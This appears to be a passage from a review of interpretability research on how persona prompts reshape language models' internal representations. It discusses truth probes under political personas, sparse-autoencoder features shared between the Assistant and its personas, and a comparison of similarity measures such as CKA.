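The rearrangement also affected behaviour. The researchers steered the model along one axis and measured the effect on its ratings along another. Under the conservative persona, these side effects correlated at 0.74 with that persona's own axis cosines and at 0.57 with the liberal persona's. Under the liberal persona, they correlated at 0.59 with its own cosines and at 0.44 with the conservative persona's. Each persona's own geometry predicted its behaviour best, but the other persona's geometry was still informative, as one would expect if the personas share much of their structure.

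### Testing probes by topic

Kozlowski and colleagues then trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements without a persona, and applied these fixed probes to controversial statements. For factual claims that liberals usually endorse, a linear probe gave a median probability of truth of 86% without a prompt, 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative persona. Claims that conservatives usually endorse moved the other way, with higher probabilities under the conservative persona. A constant shift would have moved both groups of claims in the same direction, so it can't explain the pattern. On uncontroversial statements, the linear probes remained accurate under both personas.

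To test such differences, the researchers swapped the persona labels for all statements on a topic together, because the 360 factual claims covered only 12 topics and claims on one topic are not independent. The topic-level swap suits this test better than it would suit CKA. The test statistic is the change in a probe's output, so a shift that changes this output is a real effect.

The factual claims covered 12 topics, which allow 2¹² = 4,096 ways of assigning the labels, so their smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. The study corrects for 140 comparisons using Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 140, the next by 139 and so on. Multiplying 2/4,096 by 140 gives 0.07, so a result for factual claims can be significant at the 5% level only if at least 38 other comparisons have smaller p-values. Those could come from the moral statements, which covered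 30 topics and so allow much smaller p-values. A non-significant result for a factual claim is therefore weak evidence that the persona had no effect.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* seems to contradict these findings. It examined historical characters such as Darwin, who would have believed some claims now known to be false. Prompting a model to play them changed its answers but had little effect on its internal representation of truth. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers moved the relevant false claims by only 0.05 on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

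The historical study took activations from the last token of the statement, while Kozlowski and colleagues took them from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, where persona effects were largest. A persona might affect how the model prepares its answer more than how it first processes a claim. But the historical results still held when the statement appeared in the model's own turn, so token position may not be the whole explanation. The subject matter could also contribute, because models may represent settled facts about physics more rigidly than disputed political claims.

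### Features shared by the Assistant and its personas

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to estimate how much roles share without reducing the comparison to one score. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary is the same for every role, so a given feature is always the same direction in activation space.

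In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used this method on Gemma-3-4B. The model answered emotional messages as its default Assistant and as four personas: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories about other characters. The researchers counted a feature as present in a role if its average activation there was at least half its highest average in any role.

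| Layer (of 34) | Features kept for analysis | Present in the Assistant and all four personas |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 108 | 24 |
| 17 | 225 | 20 |
| 22 | 196 | 9 |

The number of shared features fell with depth, as the personas acquired more features for their own style and subject matter. The same happened in Llama-3.1-8B, where the number common to all five personas fell from 45 to 10. Likewise, the political personas' characteristic relations appeared only from about the middle of the network onwards. Liang and colleagues found the opposite for clinical roles, whose differences faded in deeper layers. Their measure treated token-averaged activations as probability distributions, so a few outlier neurons may have dominated it.

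Some of the shared features are associated with the Assistant's character. One that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona. Features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds material of its own.

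The counts probably understate how much the roles share, because the researchers wanted features that distinguish the settings and first discarded those that were about equally active in all of them. An overall percentage of shared features therefore can't be calculated from the table. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, but the large contrast between personas and story characters recurred in Llama with a different set of autoencoders.

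In a preliminary check in this study, removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, because other features and other tokens carried the same information. The researchers therefore tested features by adding them to the activations. Liang and colleagues removed many neurons at once, but similar redundancy could still hide a role-specific contribution, which is another reason for caution about ablation.

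### Comparing the measures

The explanations in the table's last column are inferences from the formulas and study designs, because nobody has recomputed these scores with the suspected causes removed.

| Study | Measure and result | Does a known bias explain the discrepancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | CKA of 0.96–1.00 between clinical roles | Probably in part: CKA ignores constant shifts, and shared questions and dominant directions raise it |
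| Liang and colleagues | Silhouette scores of 0.11–0.14 | Possibly: roles that a probe separates easily can have low scores in many dimensions |
| Liang and colleagues | Equal damage from within-role and cross-role ablation | Possibly: the sets of neurons may overlap, and accuracy hardly depends on the role |
| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | Role vectors 37° to about 50° apart for two similar professions | Yes: the vectors keep the shift that CKA removes |
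| Usama and Chang | 97.8% probe accuracy where CKA is 0.88–1.0 | Yes, largely: the probe reads difference vectors, which keep the shift |
| Usama and Chang | Correlation of 0.997 between restrictive and permissive profiles | No: the error is to treat similar curves as similar activations |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Reversed relation between two axes in otherwise similar spaces | Yes: the change is real but involves too little of the variance to lower CKA much |
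| Danilov and colleagues | 24 shared features in an early layer, 9 in a later one | Only in part: the filter lowers the counts but doesn't explain the contrast with story characters |
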